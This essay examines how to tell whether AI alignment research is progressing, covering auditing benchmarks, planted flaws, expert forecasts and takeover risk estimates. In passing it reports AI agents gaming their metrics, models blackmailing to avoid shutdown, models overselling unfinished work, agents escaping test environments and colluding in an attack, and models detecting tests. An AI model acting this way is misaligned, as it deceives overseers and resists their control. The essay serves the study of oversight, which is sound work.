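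The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Unlike the agents, the researchers couldn't revise their methods after seeing results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, compared with 72 percent for the released version. These results cover only the ten failures, and Anthropic warns that some others are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. It also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

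### Marks's case for a score

Marks, who helped build both the 2025 auditing agents and AuditBench, argued in August 2025 that results like these could give alignment research a measure of progress that its researchers agree on. Researchers who design model architectures try to reduce a model's error in predicting text for a given amount of computing. Others make models run faster, or raise the average reward that a learning method earns in standard environments. These measures are imperfect, but researchers in each area agree that improving them probably means progress. Alignment researchers may spend months removing sycophancy from a model and then disagree about whether this was progress on alignment or only a repair.

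Marks thinks the lack of a single measurable target hurts the field in four ways. Newcomers don't know what to work on, so the field is hard to expand. Researchers argue about which approaches are paying off because they can't measure it. A few leading figures steer everyone else, though they disagree among themselves and may be wrong. And researchers partway through a project can't easily tell whether to continue, since their main feedback is how others receive the finished paper.

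Marks's remedy covers one part of the field, alignment auditing. He defines an auditing researcher's job as building tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of test models. For example, a researcher with a tool for comparing two versions of a model to see what training changed would give it to an agent and see whether the agent finds more planted flaws, rather than just check whether the differences look plausible. Marks claims only that this success rate is the right kind of metric for progress. When he wrote, there was only one good game for open-ended audits, and he expected the test models to need replacing as AI changed.

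Other researchers have since started to use AuditBench in this way. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents an add-on that trains a model to report what it has learned, and claims the best results on AuditBench so far. *Distill to Detect* (2026), on finding hidden preferences, uses the benchmark's investigator and its scoring rule, which counts a vague finding such as "the model seems biased" as a failure. By contrast, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a new detection method but leaves the comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

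The benchmark has also helped people judge which approaches work. Tools that read or alter a model's internal workings scored poorly, which led one reader of *AuditBench* on LessWrong to lower their opinion of those particular methods, while allowing that quite different ones might succeed. By April 2026 there was already a reason for such caution. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new version of honesty steering found the planted behaviour 83 to 91 percent of the time in the models trained on documents, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original version. The shared score made this improvement easy to see. Abandoning honesty steering because of its first result would have been a mistake, although the new result covers only the easier half of the test models.

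### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo objects to steering research by numbers at all. He argues that if physicists after Galileo had organised themselves around a metric, they would have lost most of the progress that followed, because nobody then could have known which numbers mattered. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and fears that if they were given a score, they would learn to optimise somebody else's proxy.

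He also regards the four drawbacks as signs of a healthy field. He thinks newcomers to a confusing field ought to be unsure what to work on, and he would rather researchers pursued different approaches when they can't tell which will win. He thinks good scientists get their feedback from experiments and learn to judge their own work, so they don't need a number to know whether a project is going well.

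Marks agreed that bad metrics do harm, but replied that he was defending one specific metric, which he had reached after long work on auditing, and asked for reasons to think it was bad. He added that a researcher with a real insight can prove it by solving a problem that nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they produced a far more powerful explosion than earlier physicists would have expected. Auditing games are such a problem, with the advantages that every auditing researcher can work on them and that improvement would show gradually over years.

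Ngo's argument gives a good reason not to use a score to direct the whole field, but it has little bearing on auditing games. One researcher can use an auditing game to compare two tools while another looks for a new theory of how models form goals. The history Ngo cites also can't show that measurement prevents discovery, since fields with good measurements have had conceptual revolutions too.

The 2026 experiments with AI agents support his worry about proxies in a way neither of them discussed. Marks was fairly relaxed about Goodhart's law because people who design models could game their metrics but mostly don't. The Claude agents in the experiments did game their metrics, in ways their supervisors hadn't foreseen. If AI systems do more of the research, scores will be under much more pressure than they were when the people using them wanted to solve the underlying problem.

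### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Marks's proposal reasonable but doubted that the test models would resemble the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at hiding information, so an investigator can often uncover it just by talking to them in enough different ways. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. Researchers could therefore raise their success rate for years by getting better at catching models that are bad at deception.

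AuditBench gives this doubt some support. Tools that did well on models trained on documents often did not help with models that had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Both kinds were versions of a 2024 model with flaws planted in it, and a capable system that hides its aims on purpose would differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found another way test models can be unrealistic. They studied 33 models that had received extra training on one narrow subject. Comparing each model's internal activity with the original's on the first few words of unrelated text revealed the subject of the training. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced cake-related words, and when the researchers amplified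 the difference in activity, it included recipes in answers about other subjects. An agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model. A tool could therefore do well in an auditing game by detecting these traces, which might be absent from a model whose flaw had emerged during ordinary training.

Builders can partly fix this by mixing unrelated text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues did so, the traces mostly disappeared, though in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. The fix addresses only one artefact that researchers happened to find, and they don't know what the others are.

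Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher, concluded that building good test models is the hard part and provides most of the value, and that the agents matter less. He expected a given method to find a given flaw almost always or almost never. If so, a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent matters less than one that finds a flaw no other tool can. Marks agreed that building good test models is hard but argued that without agents nobody could rerun a game during a project, and a test that works only once can't measure progress.

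Some of the AuditBench results look the way Roger predicted. In the easiest group of models, the investigator found a planted scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. But not all the results fit this pattern. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a strong concern for animals in 37, down from 60. An overall average hides such gains and losses, so a table of which tools find which flaws would be more useful to an auditor.

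### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds: tasks where success means making a number go up, normal science, and conceptual research. Weak-to-strong training and lowering a model's rate of sycophancy or reward hacking can belong to the number-go-up kind. He counts most experimental alignment work as normal science, and work such as describing how a future system might come to deceive its makers as conceptual research. Work can move from one kind to another. For example, researchers discussed deceptive models in theory for years before they had models capable enough to experiment on.

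Marks wants to move auditing from normal science towards the first kind, and the 2026 work shows that this is partly possible. Different groups can now run the same investigator on the same models and compare results. But he hasn't shown that a tool with a higher score would catch more of the flaws that training produces by accident.

That question is a matter of normal science for today's models but partly conceptual for later ones, because someone has to decide what a dangerous model would be like before one exists to examine. Greenblatt and Roger both see this as the difficulty. Ngo would probably go further and say the most important concepts for describing such a model don't exist yet, in which case nobody can plant the right flaw.

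Marks himself proposed a test using flaws that came to light only after companies had released a model, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o and the reward hacking of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers could give those models to auditing agents that have no information about the models' history, and check whether the tools that do best at finding planted flaws also do best at finding these. The test would still cover only flaws that somebody had eventually noticed.

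## What stalled and steady progress would look like without a target

Three hypothetical research fields look the same from outside. Each publishes a thousand papers a year, and in each, this year's AI models score better on behaviour tests than last year's. The first field is nearly finished, and its methods will soon work on any system people can build. The second has stalled. Its researchers train away the failures that tests expose, but they are no closer to making a model behave well where nobody tests. The third is short-range, meaning it has solved the problem only for present systems. Its methods make today's models reliable, but they depend on people being able to read and judge a model's work, and they will fail once people can't.

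Paper counts and rising scores fit all three, and so does much else that people take as good news. An embarrassing failure may disappear a few months after it reaches the newspapers. Users may prefer the newer models, and researchers may become more cheerful. A few observations would tell some of the fields apart:

| Observation | Nearly finished | Stalled | Short-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise on known tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
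| Outsiders keep finding new kinds of failure in current models | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| A fix works on the next model too | Usually | Seldom | Usually, for now |
| Methods work when the model knows more than its supervisors | Yes | No | No |

A fix that keeps working across several generations of models can nearly rule out a stall without showing whether the methods are about to stop working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix carries over to the next model 90 percent of the time in the nearly finished field and 30 percent of the time in the stalled one. In the short-range field it also carries over 90 percent of the time, until the generation whose work people can no longer judge. Someone who at first thinks alignment is equally likely to be any of the three then sees a fix survive three generations in a row. Multiplying each starting chance by the success rate cubed, then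 rescaling to total 100 percent, gives about 2 percent for the stalled field and about 49 percent for each of the other two.

Those two differ only in the last row of the table, and nobody can observe that difference directly until such models exist. Weak-to-strong experiments, where a weaker model stands in for the human supervisor, are an attempt to observe it early.

### What a flat score hides

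A target would at least show when a field had stalled. CASP's scores hardly moved between 2002 and 2016, and the tokamak record for the triple product dates from the 1990s. Outsiders could see that the main result in each field wasn't improving, whatever researchers were publishing.

A funder who gave up on protein structure prediction in 2014 because its scores were flat would have made a mistake. Researchers were already developing the contact predictions that ended the plateau a few years later, but the scores didn't yet reflect that work. Specialists who saw the change coming had noticed a technique that could do what earlier ones could not.

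Alignment researchers have the opposite problem. Their scores are rising, but they disagree about whether anything important is improving as well. They need the kind of secondary evidence that protein specialists used, and there are several candidates.

### Predictions and unsolved problems

Researchers who understand a subject can predict what will happen. If alignment research were advancing, researchers would make specific forecasts about how training will change a model, and most would come true. If the field were stalled, their forecasts would be vague, or they would explain each surprise afterwards.

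Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, has scored some of his own predictions. In early 2024 he named three ways models might come to pursue the wrong goals and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. He gave 5–10 percent to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and 10–15 percent to later training accidentally selecting a misaligned character for the model to play. His highest estimate, 20–25 percent, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, which might reward a model for gathering power and hiding its aims.

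By late 2025 he had lowered the figure for pre-training to 1–5 percent. Bad characters had turned up, but they were easy to detect because their bad reasoning appeared in the models' written output. Developers had done little training on long tasks, so the danger from it had hardly had a chance to appear. These results are modest, because a danger that someone thinks unlikely will usually fail to appear. If a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a real one would have had a 50 percent chance of appearing by now, not having seen it lowers the chance that it is real only to about 5 percent.

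Leike erred in the other direction. He became nervous in 2025 because the first models with heavy reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) cheated and lied a good deal, and he wrote an internal memo about it at Anthropic. Newer models did better, and he admits in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo "didn't age well."

Two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how well the field foresaw it. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had been very wrong about when she began investigating. One was the scale of the attack. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had organised themselves into teams, and 700 of them joined in. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the same investigation in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace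 Hack*, calls what happened "exactly what has been predicted," on several levels. Both may be right, since someone who expected AI systems to conspire could still be astonished by how many did. But a prediction that leaves so much room for surprise is weak evidence that anyone understands the subject.

A forecast of disaster can't be proved wrong if it always moves to the next model. *Is AI alignment on track?*, a 2023 essay, complains of hearing the same story every year: the last model was safe, the present one needs care, and the next will destroy the world. The essay reports that AI safety people seemed extremely offended by this description. The description is unfair to researchers who put dates and probabilities on their fears.

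Another sign of progress comes from Marks, who argued that a researcher with a real insight can solve a problem nobody else can. In a stalled field, each new method would outperform others on tests its inventors chose, and nobody else would need it. The sign is unreliable when researchers pick a problem because it suits their method.

The AI agents that outscored 28 experienced researchers at reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour come close to meeting this standard. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also reports that giving the agents the humans' ideas at the start did not improve their results. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer.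 They also write that whether automation speeds up alignment research as a whole "is hard to measure."

Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on problems without a clear right answer, which he calls "hard fuzzy tasks," but made little progress. He doesn't really know why. His best guess is that extra reasoning didn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which the team had answers. Ryan Greenblatt is somewhat more encouraging about overseeing models cleverer than their supervisors. He told Transformer that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

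### Fixes that last and questions that close

Needing a new remedy for an old failure with each new model would suggest a stall. Leike gives an example of a remedy that lasted. Earlier models would blackmail people in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. To stop this, Anthropic prepared example conversations, reinforcement learning tasks and artificial data for training the program that assigns rewards. From Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0," and it was still at that level when Leike wrote in January 2026.

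That covers less than four months and very few models, and Anthropic trains each model afresh, so the method lasted but had to be applied again to each one. A remedy may also teach a model to recognise the test. Leike has some evidence against this for Opus 4.5. His team found and removed training data that was making the model quick to suspect tests. The finished model suspected tests much less often and also misbehaved less, so suspicion was probably not what kept its scores good. Later Claude models have become more suspicious, and this evidence doesn't cover them.

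Other failures have persisted through several generations of models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt writes that models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. This is compatible with Leike's example, because developers can train away a failure they can recognise, such as blackmail, much more easily than one they can't, such as sloppy work that looks finished. One would expect this pattern in a short-range field.

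Researchers also make progress by settling questions for good. According to Transformer, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated in 2019 whether AI would ever understand human values. Systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and it was unclear how to put values into them. Language models then learned a great deal about values from human writing. Few researchers now doubt that models can understand what people want, although OpenAI's o3 showed that a model can understand this and still do something else.

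Researchers still disagree about whether current models are aligned (Hubinger thinks most are, and Greenblatt disagrees) and about which work counts as alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of a model's answers, makes it better behaved and also more useful, so some regard it as ordinary product development. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 forum post, sums up the attitude as "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities."

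A question can seem closed because the people on one side have left. When reassured researchers leave, as Garriga-Alonso did, those who remain look more worried as a group. The field can also look less worried if people who think the problem is hopeless with current methods never join.

### Incidents and estimates

The number of serious incidents is a poor guide to progress unless it is adjusted for how much people use AI and what they let it do. Suppose AI systems cause three serious incidents in 10 million tasks one year and six in 100 million the next. The count has doubled, but the rate per task has fallen by 80 percent. If each of the later incidents does ten times as much harm, though, the harm per task has doubled. If the field is advancing, harm per task should fall even as systems take on more important work.

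Nobody publishes the figures needed to calculate this for the whole industry. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major incidents by September 2026 in which agents escaped closed test environments and did things nobody had authorised. OpenAI had apparently known about one of them for many months before it became public. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and OpenAI's first real public account to the end of July. A quarter with no reported incidents may therefore only mean that companies haven't disclosed them yet. The incidents of 2026 were clearly more serious than the deleted test files of 2025, but the models were also far more skilled and had more access, so the record doesn't show whether they had become less reliable.

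If a field is working things out, its experts' estimates should move closer together, for reasons they can explain to each other. The 2023 essay put the range of estimates for an AI catastrophe at 0.1 to 99.9 percent. More recent figures are hard to compare because they answer different questions:

- David Dalrymple's 5–8 percent is the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress.
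- Dario Amodei's 25 percent is the chance that things go "really, really badly."
- Greenblatt's 7 percent is the risk from misaligned AI that would remain if governments cooperated and paid for much more safety work.

Russell did not give Transformer a percentage. He thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

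Dalrymple's earlier figure was 40–50 percent. Moving from the middle of that range to the middle of the new one requires evidence that is about twelve times as likely to appear in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. He says he changed his estimate because current models are more aligned than he had expected and using AI to oversee AI looks promising. Hubinger accepts much of the same evidence about present models but doesn't think it is strong evidence about later ones. If a short-range field and a nearly finished one would both produce well-behaved models in 2026, that evidence can't favor one over the other by anything close to a factor of twelve.

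Agreement could mislead as well, since experts read the same forums and often work for the same few companies.

| Sign | If the field is advancing | If it has stalled | How it misleads | Record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions come true | Specific forecasts succeed | Forecasts are vague or wrong | Loose forecasts fit any outcome | Mixed, and few forecasts were specific |
| New methods solve new problems | Outsiders need the method | It wins only on its makers' tests | Makers pick suitable problems | Good where benchmarks exist, poor on fuzzy tasks |
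| Fixes last | One recipe works on later models | Every model needs a new recipe | Models may learn the test | Blackmail stayed near zero; overselling persisted |
| Questions stay closed | Old debates end | Old debates return | Dissenters leave | Closed on understanding values, open on whether models are aligned |
| Incidents relative to stakes | Harm per task falls | Harm per task rises | Companies disclose late | More serious incidents, no common measure of use |
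| Estimates converge | Experts agree, for stated reasons | Experts stay apart | Experts copy each other | Far apart, and about different events |

This record is least consistent with a nearly finished field, because people who look hard at current models still find serious new failures. It doesn't fit a complete stall well either, since some remedies have worked and kept working. The short-range description fits best, though mainly because it implies so little about what happens next.

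### Rival readings of 2026

In March 2026, Boaz Barak drew the disagreement as a set of curves in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. The graphs contain no data, and he describes them as his intuitions. They show capability rising exponentially and alignment improving on several measures, but more slowly than the stakes are rising. Barak thinks the field has already passed the point where people could supervise models reliably by themselves, and that alignment kept improving anyway because developers can use models to monitor other models. The last graph shows that society isn't ready for AI and isn't getting ready.

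The graphs show something a single score would miss, that a field can improve every year and still fall further behind what people need from it. But this depends on the slopes, and nobody has a common unit for alignment and stakes, so another researcher could draw the lines crossing the other way with equal justification. Barak works on making alignment improve faster, which he thinks will take many rounds of experiment rather than one clever idea.

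The reassured researchers in Transformer rely on the same gradual progress. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will be so far ahead of the others that its first failure leaves no chance to try again. Models improve slowly during training, and each one is very expensive to build. Leike and Hubinger agree that repeated attempts help, but they are less reassured because those attempts have so far involved systems whose work people can read.

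Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has a scale for how hard alignment might be. It runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in computer science, to "impossible." Hubinger rates the problem as no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, and he expects them to manage that. But he thinks the problem could still be as hard as Apollo, and that the successes so far have done little to rule this out.

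*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns Olah's scale into a list of techniques, ordered by how hard alignment would have to be for each to become necessary. Human feedback is enough at level 2. Researchers need AI help with supervision at level 4, tools that read a model's internal workings at level 6, and a theory that predicts misbehaviour before it appears at level 8. In 2023 the post placed both the techniques in use and those that current models required between levels 2 and 3, and suggested that the field's job is to keep the techniques in use ahead of what models require. This definition of progress has the advantage of allowing for a rising requirement, but the ordering is the author's guess, and researchers learn which level they needed only when techniques from a lower level fail.

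A 2026 forum estimate used person-years of work to try to place alignment on Olah's scale. Language models supplied rough totals of 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for steam-engine safety and more than three million for Apollo and the rocketry before it. Alignment research so far came to between 3,600 and 27,000. Steam-engine safety had reached the low figure by about 1870, with most of the detailed work still to do, and at the high figure it was almost finished or already done. The author guessed that alignment lies between steam engines and Apollo in difficulty and is 10 to 20 percent complete. The percentage depends on that judgement because person-years don't measure progress, and the stalled field in the thought experiment works as many hours as the other two.

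Paul Christiano was much more alarmed in November 2026. In a Toronto lecture that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would control events and nobody could stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if developers continued as fast as possible. A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the next year at about 10 percent. The two estimates are consistent because he also said the first-year risk would be well above 10 percent if developers raced ahead. A steady 10 percent a year comes to 27 percent over three years, while a coin flip requires about 21 percent a year.

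Christiano's warning rests mainly on evidence about capability, not on a claim that alignment research has stalled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind because of a finding by METR and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. This evidence suggests that alignment research has less time, so the field could advance at a constant pace and still finish too late. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also gave a reason to distrust good scores, which is that models can detect tests and already adjust to an evaluator's apparent preferences, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

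Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism is the most fundamental because it concerns whether the field can judge progress at all. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of his 2022 essay, argues that the field is making no real progress, has no "recognition function" to identify it, and would produce mostly noise if given a billion dollars. He blames incentives that lead researchers to choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, then publish and get more funding.

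Auditing games partly address this, because they show which tools find more planted flaws, whoever built them. Yudkowsky could reply that this is just the sort of problem on which people can appear to succeed, and that reply has some force because it's still unclear whether planted flaws resemble real ones. But his two claims support each other less than they seem to. If nobody in the field can recognise progress, its members' optimism is worth little, but someone who says that no progress has happened also needs a way to recognise it.

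### What would count against each view

Some of these people have more or less said what would prove them wrong. Barak wrote in March that the absence of much scheming or collusion among models was perhaps the best news so far, because it lets one model monitor another. He added that if models became schemers, alignment would be hard even to measure. The investigation that surprised Cotra came out five months later and described hundreds of agents colluding. It should lower the confidence of anyone who relied on that good news, though it doesn't show that a model appointed as a monitor would cover for the others.

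A sudden jump in capability would weaken Garriga-Alonso's view, which assumes there will be time to learn from failures. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. If 2027 passes without anything like that, it will somewhat support Garriga-Alonso's view, though Christiano's estimate already makes that the more likely outcome.

Hubinger's largest worry is that if developers train models heavily on long real-world tasks, the training will favour agents that fake good behaviour. If developers did this and the models stayed honest, he would have reason to lower his estimate of the risk. Good behaviour alone wouldn't show that the models were honest, because he expects them to fake it. He has some hope for reading models' internal workings. He argues that a more capable model can act better in a test, but isn't clearly better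 at avoiding the thought that it is acting.

Yudkowsky's argument is the hardest to test by experiment. *AGI Ruin* holds that a sufficiently aware system can choose its outputs to deceive people, so they can't rely on watching its behaviour. On this view, neither better audit scores nor a year without incidents should reassure anyone about such a system. The argument could be right, but supporters who discount good behaviour in advance can't count bad behaviour as strong support unless they also predict when each will appear. Yudkowsky describes a healthier effort as one whose leading members look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others. Outsiders could look for this, though it is evidence about how people work rather than about whether their methods are effective.

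### The cost of a wrong verdict

People have to act before this is settled, and the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the chance that the field has stalled. Let A be the cost of acting as though it had stalled when it is really advancing, and B the cost of the opposite mistake. Acting on a stall is the better choice when pB is greater than (1 − p)A, which means when

p > A / (A + B)

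If wrongly assuming a stall and wrongly assuming progress are equally bad, someone should act as if research has stalled only when a stall is more likely than not. If wrongly assuming progress is 20 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Two people who both put the chance of a stall at 15 percent could therefore give opposite advice without either making an error, and much of the argument over whether alignment is "on track" may be about how bad each mistake would be.

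A developer that wrongly believes its methods work may release a system that nobody can later stop, so the harm could be enormous. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that a technique too weak for the real problem can add to this danger, because it will still make a system look aligned in the short term and so can hide the misbehaviour it fails to remove. If the problem turned out to be easy, the same technique would be what people needed.

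A is not small either. An unnecessary delay would postpone whatever good the systems could do and take attention from problems that matter more if alignment is easy, such as people misusing obedient AI. A also depends on how people respond to a supposed stall. Funders who abandon alignment research may end work that was about to succeed, as a funder of protein-structure prediction could have done in 2014, whereas slowing AI development would give that work more time.

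Whether anyone can slow development is a separate dispute. Barak thinks a pause is impractical and doubts that governments would use the time well. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, and his reason doesn't depend on how alignment research is going. He argues that their security is too weak to prevent theft, so if they slowed down later for safety, a rival with stolen methods could carry on. He thinks fixing their security would take months, possibly six to twelve. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) started on different sides of that question. They revised their statements in private until neither wanted to change anything more, and found that they had convinced each other on many points.

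The consequences of being wrong also depend on the decision. Garriga-Alonso can return to alignment research if it turns out he left too early, but a company that lets a badly aligned system run its own research and train its successor may not be able to reverse that decision.
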